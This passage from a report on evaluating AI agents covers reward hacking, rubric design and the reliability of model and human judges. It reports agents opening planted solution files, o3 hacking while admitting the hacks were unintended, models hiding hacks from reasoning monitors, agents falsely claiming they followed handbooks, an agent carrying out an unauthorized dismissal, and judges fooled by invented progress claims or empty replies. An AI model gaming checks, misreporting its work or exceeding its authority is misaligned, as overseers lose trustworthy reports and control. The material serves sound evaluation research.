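This sensitivity may explain why results on ImpossibleBench problems range from 7% for Vaid's lone agents to 78–100% for Roth and colleagues' models. Vaid's instructions banned special cases, but the models and tasks also differed.

Roth and colleagues tested how specific a warning has to be. The table shows how often each agent opened the planted files.

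| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access files with solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
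| Don't read the "admin" folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The most effective instructions describe the shortcut, but an evaluator who knows about a shortcut can usually remove it. The general warning in the second row is more realistic, but even with it, every agent opened the files in at least 11.8% of runs. Precise wording can also create loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban on reading the folder didn't cover running the programs inside it.

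Other experiments found that such instructions helped even less. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested o3 on a task where it planned to hack in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, such differences could be chance, but no wording brought the rate below 70%. The model didn't seem to misunderstand the task, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention. In *BAITBENCH*, an added rule about validation clearly helped only one of seven agents, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%.

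### Reviewing what the agent did

The evaluator can look afterwards for any cheating that gets through. On EvilGenie's problems with sound tests, a GPT-5 judge that read the final code missed no known hacks or incomplete solutions and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to the judge's results, but this was based on only 12 examples. Larger programs are harder to review. Zhong and colleagues' model reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

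Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues report METR's findings that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs, and that a model reviewer missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. A reviewer with those error rates would flag about 15 of the 18 hacks and about 35 honest runs. About 70% of its flags would be false, so people still have to read the flagged transcripts.

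The agent's own account can't replace this review. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Of the four models Hu and colleagues trained, two hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so for nearly all of theirs.

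Reviewers can also rely too much on the check they are supposed to verify. When Hu and colleagues showed model reviewers that a submission had passed the manipulable tests, most accepted more hacks. Reviewers should therefore judge the work before they see its test result. Stricter reviewing also has a drawback, since even the reviewers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions.

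In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized models in training whenever a monitor that read their reasoning caught them hacking. As Vaid describes the result, models under strong training pressure kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. METR suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring program, so that the hack stops earning a reward and the monitor remains useful for finding the next one.

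## Writing criteria for work no program can check

Most of the checks so far have been programs that test code. People also ask agents for legal briefs, travel plans and market reports, and no program can decide whether they are good. A language model or a person has to judge them, and the reliability of that judgement depends partly on how the criteria are worded.

### Four reasons a program can't decide

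Sometimes quality is a matter of degree. For example, a company's lawyer may ask an agent to make an indemnification clause, which sets out who pays if something goes wrong, more favourable to the company. Many revisions would do that, some more than others, and no obvious line separates success from failure.

Other tasks have many right answers. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday requests, mentions a user who is moving from Florida to Minnesota. One good plan might begin with housing and another with work, so a program that compared plans with a stored answer would reject most of the good ones. The user would also expect advice on cold weather without asking for it.

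The outcome of some work isn't known until long after the work is finished. A court may take months to rule on a brief, and even then the ruling is little evidence of how well the brief was written. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law is clear.

People may also recognize what they want only when they see it. A business owner who wants advertising copy in the company's voice may be unable to describe that voice until a draft gets it wrong. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people kept revising their grading criteria because they had to grade a model's outputs to discover what those criteria were.

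A market report has all four problems. Its argument can be more or less convincing, many outlines would work, its forecasts may take years to test, and the client may notice what is missing only after reading a draft.

### Splitting up "write a good market report"

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a good market report on public fast charging for electric cars. Anthropic suggests judging such research separately on groundedness (whether the sources support the claims), coverage (whether the key facts are there) and source quality (whether the sources are authoritative or just the first ones the agent found). *EverydayBench* bases its criteria on the user's explicit requirements and others a reasonable user would expect. It uses direct tests for whatever a program can check, such as arithmetic and file structure, and leaves qualitative judgements to a rubric that describes work worth 1,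 3 and 5 points.

For the market report, the split could look like this:

| Part of "good" | Criterion | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The report is one file with at most six sources | A program |
| Arithmetic | The regional figures add up to the national total | A program |
| Quotations | Each quotation appears word for word on the cited page | A program |
| Groundedness | The quoted passage supports the claim | A model with the page open |
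| Coverage | The report says how busy a charger must be to break even | A model |
| Source quality | An operator's losses come from its official accounts | A model with the source open |
| Balance | At least one source argues that the business is unattractive | A model |
| Emphasis | The report leads with what matters most for this manager's decision | The manager |
| Foresight | The forecast for 2029 is right | Nobody until 2029 |

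Anthropic recommends judging each dimension separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown", so that it doesn't have to guess when evidence is missing.

Wording also affects how well judges agree. *LH-Bench* (2026) replaced eight model-written rubrics with four expert-written ones that drew observable yes-or-no boundaries. Two judges may disagree about whether an agent "planned well", but both can see whether it created a certain file before it wrote any components. Agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's κ, rose by 0.15. The number of rubrics and their weights also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole gain. The file example also grades a step instead of the result.

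### What the split loses

A list of criteria covers only what its author thought of. When investment bankers reviewed the same work for *BankerToolBench* (2026), each found different flaws, and the rubrics grew to more than 100 criteria. *FinProBench* (2026), another finance benchmark, has a median of 43 criteria per rubric. It does not break everything down into single facts because complex tasks would then need more than 1,000 items.

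A weighted total can let high marks in one area hide a serious failure in another, as on the login task, so *FinProBench* gives catastrophic failures negative weight. A total is also easy to mistake for a success rate. *RubricCraft* (2026), which grades spreadsheet work, warns that a score of 85% means 85% of the available marks, not success on 85% of tasks.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested whether rubrics miss differences that experts notice. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, practising lawyers either scored the answers against an expert rubric or chose the better answer in each pair.

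| | Rubric | Choosing between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the intended answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The better and worse answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. However, the better answers were also longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. Careful legal work may need more words, so this isn't necessarily bias, but it makes the advantage of pairwise choice harder to interpret. These rubrics may also have poorly matched the differences the prompts created.

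An agent can't tell from a pairwise choice when to stop, because the better of two drafts may still be inadequate. A harness could stop the agent when a draft beats a sample the manager has accepted, but someone has to supply that sample. The choice also gives the agent no list of faults to fix.

Experts' comments on drafts can restore some of the missing criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) built rubrics from such comments and refined them over several rounds. The refined rubrics covered more of the experts' reference criteria, but in some fields they also gained inappropriate ones. Overall agreement with the reference rubrics improved in four of six fields.

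### A rubric as the stopping rule

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service has a feature called "outcomes" that turns a rubric into a shared criterion. Here an outcome is a target for the agent, not the final state of the environment. The user supplies a description of the work and a rubric. After each draft, the harness starts a grader with its own context window, so the grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The grader judges each criterion and explains any failures to the agent, which revises the draft.

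Unlike the model behind `/goal`, which reads only the conversation, this grader can open files and web pages. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop allows three rounds by default and at most 20. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric | The session becomes idle |
| `needs_revision` | The grader found gaps | The agent starts another round |
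| `max_iterations_reached` | The rounds ran out | The agent gets one closing turn, which nobody grades |
| `failed` | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The session becomes idle |
| `interrupted` | Someone interrupted the session | The user can start a new outcome |

None of these results is specifically for an agent that is blocked, for example because the only acceptable source is behind a paywall.

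### A grader that opens every source

In *Outcomes*, a guide on Anthropic's site, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate the loop with a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging. They warn that a grader will approve nearly everything unless the rubric makes it produce evidence. A grader told to check that the brief "covers" demand charges (fees that depend on a customer's peak power use) can pass the brief for having a paragraph on the subject. Their rubric therefore requires a figure, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating costs.

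The grader also has to open every cited page, search it for the exact quotation and decide whether the quotation supports the claim. If a page doesn't load, the rubric forbids using a copy from another site, because that would let the agent replace a dead source with an unreliable one. Nowicki and Bhat advise stating what counts as proof and leaving the method to the grader, because a prescribed command may be unavailable. They also advise listing what the grader should ignore, so that it doesn't send the work back over style.

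The first draft met five of the seven coverage requirements. It gave no figure for demand charges, and it cited a news site for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. In the second draft, the agent added the figure and cited a document from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website for the losses. The grader rejected that source because it was a press release EVgo had filed, and the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The agent then cited EVgo's annual report, and the third evaluation returned `satisfied`. The run took just under 13 minutes.

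Even this pass looks doubtful. The rubric required the operator's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the agent cited the 2024 report in a run that took place in May 2026. US public companies report every quarter, so newer reports should have existed. The quotation cited as support for the loss was also only the heading of a financial table and didn't include the loss itself. The grader's explanation mentions neither problem. The same verdict ended the run and graded the work, so someone would have to reread the brief to find them.

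Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks, success improved by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These are the vendor's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or explain who judged success. If the rubric used to guide revisions was also used to score the results, some improvement would be almost guaranteed.

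### Turning a company handbook into code

Judgement is much easier to check once experts have turned it into rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. It pairs each of its 824 ordinary-language criteria with a `verify()` function that inspects the final files, messages and calendars without using a model as a judge.

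About 28% of the criteria check that the agent did not do something. In one task, the agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar with 283 events. Three criteria check the interviews, and another requires exactly 286 events at the end, which catches extra, missing and duplicate entries. A similar count fails any agent that sends an email, even to ask a sensible question.

An agent passed a run only if it met every criterion. As of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best result, passing 36.2% of runs. Allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, but the failed criterion could be an essential control, such as an approval.

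In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming that it had followed the handbook. In a pharmacy task, the rules barred submitting lab results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an expired result without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

This approach takes a lot of expert work and depends on the handbook. The functions can check whether the right person approved an expense because a rule names that person, but they couldn't check whether a market report gives sound advice, since no handbook settles that.

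### Hiding the agent's account from the grader

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs no task-specific code. When the computer-use agent reports that it has finished, a "finish gate" starts a separate model that receives the original request and can inspect the machine but not change it. This model doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, so these can't influence its verdict. The gate can return work to the agent up to three times. In one run, it found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 events to a calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder.

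Yang, Jian and colleagues compared the gate's final verdicts with the benchmark's own grades on 108 long tasks.

| Final verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |
| The agent never called the gate | 0 | 3 |

The gate was right in eight of its nine rejections, but it passed 68 of the 76 flawed results it checked. If it had also been the grader, the reported success rate would have been 89% instead of 27%. It was more useful as a stopping rule. Without it, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, although the difference is only four tasks.

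The researchers attribute most of the wrong passes to errors of reasoning. The gate is good at finding missing files and unsaved edits. But if the agent misread an instruction and calculated the wrong total, a second model that reads the instruction the same way will get the same total, even if the agent's account is hidden from it.

### Checking the rubric before the work

A rubric can be wrong before anyone uses it. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) generates workplace tasks and private rubrics from a graph of each task. The graph links evidence to the decisions it should determine, decisions to the limits they share, and each decision to everything that must change as a result. For example, an agent that books the right flight may still have to update a schedule and a budget.

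Two reviews compare the rubric with the task. One traces every original requirement through to the rubric to catch omissions that would lead to false passes. The other checks the rubric against only the materials the agent will see, to catch criteria that those materials don't support and that would lead to false fails.

The judge then inspects the finished files and can write and run its own scripts. This is useful for catching errors like the one in a recovery plan that allocated 970 units of a part when only 770 were available. To measure the benefit, Hao and colleagues let two versions of the judge choose which of a model's runs to use for further training. One version could run scripts, and the other read a text description of the files before and after each run.

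| Runs used for training | AutomationBench tasks passed | Harvey LAB criteria passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.3% | 74.0% |
| Chosen by the text-only judge | 13.2% | 75.3% |
| Chosen by the judge with scripts | 18.3% | 77.9% |

AutomationBench tests work across software services, and Harvey LAB tests legal work. The judge with scripts did more checking but produced only 11% more text. The experiment measures how useful the chosen runs were for training one model, so it doesn't show how often either judge was wrong.

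### Reporting what the agent could establish

Some work shouldn't end in a single pass or fail. OpenAI gives the example of asking Codex to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper on using neural networks to reduce financial risk. The paper doesn't include the random seeds, training data or saved models, so nobody could repeat the original runs exactly. An agent told only to "reproduce the paper" would therefore have either worked indefinitely or overstated its result.

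OpenAI instead asked for the strongest reproduction the evidence allowed. The request included an attempt at every headline result and a report that distinguished between levels of support. The same format would suit the market report.

| Status | *Deep Hedging* | A possible entry in the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Codex reproduced a reference price from a standard financial model | A company's annual report states its loss |
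| Approximate | Newly trained networks came close to the paper's hedge | A consultant's model gives a break-even point |
| Blocked | Codex couldn't replay the original training | A private company doesn't publish its profits |

Each entry also records how the agent tested the claim, what evidence it found and what remains uncertain. The run can end when every claim has a status and supporting evidence. A program can check that no entry is empty, and a model or person can judge whether each status is justified.

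This format makes it easier for an agent to be honest, but it also lets the agent avoid work by marking difficult claims as blocked. Each blocked entry should list what the agent tried and what would allow it to continue. The grader should count confirmed and blocked claims separately, because otherwise a report full of blocked claims could receive the same passing grade as a complete one.

### When a person should decide

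An agent should hand over a decision when the answer depends on someone's preferences or authority, or on facts it can't find, but it doesn't have to ask as soon as information is missing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's attention. Each can search existing records, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or submit a question. An agent writing the market report could look up the manager's preferred format in earlier reports and draft the cost section while it waits to hear which region matters most. Agents with other work to do can also ask sooner, presumably because waiting delays them less, and this increases the demands on the person.

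Agents are poor at recognizing when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. Some of the drop is by design, because an agent can't solve a task without resolving every gap.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests for the opposite error, because an agent that always asks is useless. An automated pipeline generated its 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they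 shouldn't.

The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved finding information. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared partway through a task, the agent had already seen it and carried on. A harness that requires approval before a cancellation or payment doesn't depend on the agent noticing the problem.

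The question also has to reach the right person. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, a vice-president orders an immediate dismissal, but the handbook allows only two other people to authorize it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead anyway.

For the market report, the harness could end the run once the draft passes the criteria that the program and the model check, then send the manager the draft with a list of open questions. The agent is then finished, but its work has no final grade until the manager has read it.

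## How far model and human judges can be trusted

The manager who reads the market report may disagree with the model that passed it, and either could be wrong. To measure a judge's reliability, evaluators usually have experts and the judge separately grade the same sample of finished work, then compare the verdicts.

The simplest way to compare a judge with experts is agreement, the share of verdicts that match. When most of the work is good, a judge can reach high agreement while catching few of the failures. Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 reports and reject the other 10. These three invented judges each agree with the experts on 90 reports.

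| Judge | Good reports passed (of 90) | Bad reports passed (of 10) | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 86 | 6 | 4% | 60% | 0.39 |
| C | 81 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.59 |

The false-pass rate is the share of bad reports the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good reports it rejects. Judge A passes every report, so it is useless despite its 90% agreement.

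Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, distinguishes the three judges, but it also depends on the proportion of bad reports. If half the reports were bad and Judge C kept the same error rates, its agreement would still be 90% but its κ would be 0.80. Comparing κ across different sets of work can therefore mislead, and anyone choosing a judge also needs both error rates.

Real judges show the same effect. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in saved agent runs. The model agreed with the people 88.0% of the time, but κ was only 0.54. In *D3-Gym* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one of the researchers on 48 of 52 outputs (92.3%) from scientific data analysis. That agreement was only about four points higher than in *AlphaDiana*, but κ was 0.85. All four of GPT-5.2's errors were false fails, which suited the team because it wanted to keep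 low-quality tasks out of its collection.

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct an average score. Let r be the true success rate, α the false-pass rate and β the false-fail rate. The judge then passes a share q = (1 − β)r + α(1 − r) of the runs, which gives

r = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

Suppose a judge passes 10% of failed runs (α), fails 30% of successful runs (β), and passes 46% of runs overall. Correcting for these error rates gives a true success rate of 60%. The correction doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, and it works only if the error rates still hold for the new work. They may not hold when the agent changes, since a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot.

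### Model judges on agent runs

Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, checked its model judges on runs by current models. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) sent assistants on errands in a simulated world with traps, such as a chance to email someone the user hadn't approved. Programs first checked mailboxes and business records, and judges from two model families then ruled only on what the programs couldn't settle.

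The researchers then read every violation that the graders flagged. The evaluation recorded violations in 163 of 518 trap runs by assistants built on GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with only basic instructions. The researchers counted 76 clear harms and attributed the other flags to debatable harms, grader errors or faults in the test setup. The graders missed only four violations. The researchers found no clear harm in the 10 flagged runs by Fo itself, but they work for the company that sells Fo.

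Model judges can be far too strict. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with people on whether tool-using agents had broken written policies in 207 cases. The judge flagged 159 cases and the people flagged 42. The judge caught 38 of those 42 violations but also raised 121 false alarms. The people disagreed with each other on only one case, so the policies were clear enough to apply.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had better results with judges from four model families. Three annotators labelled 100 agent runs with good agreement (κ of 0.78), and by majority vote they failed 56 of the runs. All four judges reached substantial agreement with the majority verdicts, but some leaned towards passing failed runs and others towards failing successful ones. The default judge, a Sonnet model, passed 2 of the 56 failed runs, while another judge passed 10. The Sonnet model would be the safer of the two for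 deciding when an agent can stop.

A judge's reliability also depends on what it has to decide. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested three judges on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed closely with human annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result.

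Small errors on individual criteria can add up to many wrong verdicts on whole tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) gave a model judge and a coded check the same checklist for 120 computer-use runs. The model agreed with people on 92.2% of items but on only 95 of the 120 tasks (79%). The coded check agreed with them on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks (94%). The coded check could read the exact state of the application, while the model had to infer it from partial evidence such as screenshots, where a slightly wrong run can look right.

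### A judge built to read every screenshot

Better access to the evidence can help more than a stronger model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks. It writes a rubric from the task alone, then scores every screenshot of the run for relevance to each criterion. It examines the most relevant ones, giving screenshots priority over the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

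The researchers compared it with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, after upgrading both to the same GPT-5.2 model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by an outside company labelled another 106.

| Judge | In-house runs: false passes | In-house runs: false fails | In-house runs: κ | Outside runs: false passes | Outside runs: false fails | Outside runs: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
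| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The outside runs are the fairer test because the team used the in-house runs to develop its judge, the Universal Verifier. On the outside runs, it passed far fewer bad runs than the other judges did but still rejected almost a third of the good ones.

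Upgrading only the model mainly made WebVoyager stricter. On the in-house runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut its false passes from 45% to 10% but raised its false fails from 24% to 44%.

The choice of judge can change an agent's score by almost 20 percentage points. On the WebVoyager benchmark, a web agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. Some of that difference probably comes from the Universal Verifier marking successful runs as failures, so the true rate may lie in between.

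### Preference for a model's own work

A model may judge its own work more generously. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while caring for patients, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one.

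For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A rank of 1 is best. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is +2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score.

All eight models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places. This bias persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria and weakened by only about 0.09 places when they revealed the models' names. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

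No doctor ranked these answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that the other judges were right. It also doesn't show why the preference occurs. A model might favour a familiar style, or it might repeat its own mistake. If it treats a wrong dose as correct when it answers, it will probably do the same when it grades.

Precise yes-or-no criteria don't stop model judges from favoring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so they knew the right verdicts. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own work by its rate on work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

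On programming problems, most of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on these problems, at 97%, so its ratio is based on fairly rare errors. On instructions such as the ban on commas, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

The bias can still affect a ranking. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against rubrics written by people, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Several judges graded their own work more harshly than others' work, so judges don't always favor themselves. The reference verdicts also came from a panel of models, not doctors.

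Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader on GPT-5 for *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work. The grader agreed less with human experts when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. This is a reason to be careful with harnesses such as Claude Code's `/goal`, where by default one Claude model judges another's progress.

### Confident narration and empty answers

An agent's account of its work can change a judge's verdict even when the work is the same. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 web-agent runs without changing their actions or the screens. In one run, an agent that was supposed to book a trip from 30 March clicked 31 March, and a judge failed the run because of the wrong date. The judge passed the run after the researchers inserted a claim that the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed it.

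Invented progress misled judges the most, raising two judges' false-pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Confident wording without new claims had a smaller effect. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning helped, but several were still easy to mislead, and greater resistance often meant rejecting more good runs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary runs didn't predict how well it resisted being misled.

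These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. It is safer to withhold the agent's account from the judge, as Yang, Jian and colleagues did with their finish gate.

Older judges could accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers trained to resist such replies almost never accepted them. Adding a few blank or meaningless answers to a judge's test set is an easy way to check for this fault.

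### When more judges don't help

If nine judges each have a 30% chance of passing a wrong answer, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will pass only about 10% of wrong answers.

Now suppose that a third of the wrong answers are convincing, and that each judge passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each judge still passes 30% of wrong answers overall. A majority vote of nine judges would pass about 98% of the convincing answers and almost none of the others, or about 33% of all wrong answers, which is slightly worse than a single judge.

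Iyengar found this pattern in the verdicts of eight model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the judges.

A higher false-pass rate doesn't by itself make voting harmful, because the majority may also pass more correct answers. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k verdicts passes a correct answer, and F_k the chance that it passes a wrong one. Iyengar proves that voting lowers precision, the share of passes that are correct, exactly when

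F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In other words, voting lowers precision if it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

| Going from one verdict to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the share of tasks solved | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

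The extra verdicts cost nine times as much and brought no improvement on MATH-500, but they helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The judges and the answers came from older models, so newer models may give different numbers, but the condition applies to any set of judges. A developer can check whether it holds on a sample of work with known answers before paying for a panel.

When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families into a panel, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The benefit came mostly from including good judges, and less from the variety of families. Requiring every judge to approve an answer would reduce false passes further, but it would also reject more good work and still pass any wrong answer that fools the whole panel.

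### Maintainers and patches that pass tests

Experts aren't perfectly reliable either. METR (2026) had four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches were for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The main analysis counted patches that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

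The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR didn't reveal who had written each patch, though some maintainers may have recognized the previously accepted ones or guessed the author from the style.

METR used the 68% as a baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests, compared with about 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Dividing by 68% is fair only if the maintainers' inconsistency affects AI patches and human patches in the same proportion.

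Not all of these rejections mean that the tests were wrong about what they measured. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but others had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which the tests never checked. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive comments and revise, so the rejected patches may have been easy to improve.

Estimates of what agents can do depend heavily on whether tests or maintainers judge the work. When tests were used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That task length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. These estimates are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark have similar lengths, and all five models are now old.

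METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found an even sharper contrast on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects with strict standards, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches in full, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to use. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and one also had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that such patches would take about 26 minutes to fix, a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

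### Experts who disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts in 44 occupations, from engineering to journalism, to compare pieces of finished work for 220 tasks. Some pieces were by people and some by models, and the experts weren't told which. Two experts who compared the same pair agreed 70.8% of the time, while an automatic grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

The automatic grader's agreement rate is about five points below the experts', and neither rate is corrected for chance. Graders score a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a tie against a preference counts as half. Two graders who flipped coins and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time. The experts' agreement is 20.8 points above that baseline and the automatic grader's is 15.7, about three-quarters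 as much. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

People can also agree with each other and still miss a fault. In the study of web judges, annotators labelled each run, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier identified a fault they had overlooked. This suggests the original labels were too lenient, but a confident explanation may also have persuaded some annotators, and the study's design can't fully separate the two effects. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that human experts had marked as successful in another benchmark, and counted eight as failures under their own guidelines.

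The more human annotators disagree, the less a comparison with them can prove about a judge. On the outside runs in the web study, κ between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, and the Universal Verifier matched that with 0.58. A judge can therefore be "as good as human agreement" even when that agreement is modest. When experts often disagree, evaluators should settle the disputed cases or clarify the criterion before using the labels to choose a judge.

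### The cost of human review

Each comparison in *GDPval* took an expert more than an hour. The main results used nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one expert. Long agent runs also take a lot of work to review. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes computer-use runs with hundreds of steps, where a reviewer has to follow how each step depends on the earlier ones.

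Human review is slow, which limits its use inside an agent's loop. An agent could finish several more drafts in the hour an expert needs to assess one. Anthropic also warns that tired reviewers, or a change of reviewers, can affect the results. METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again with a different patch, and found that they didn't. This doesn't rule out an effect from fatigue within a long session.

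Anthropic therefore recommends using experts to calibrate a model judge and reviewing its verdicts only occasionally once it works well. These reviews have to include runs that the judge passed, or reviewers won't find any false passes.

### Judging inside a loop

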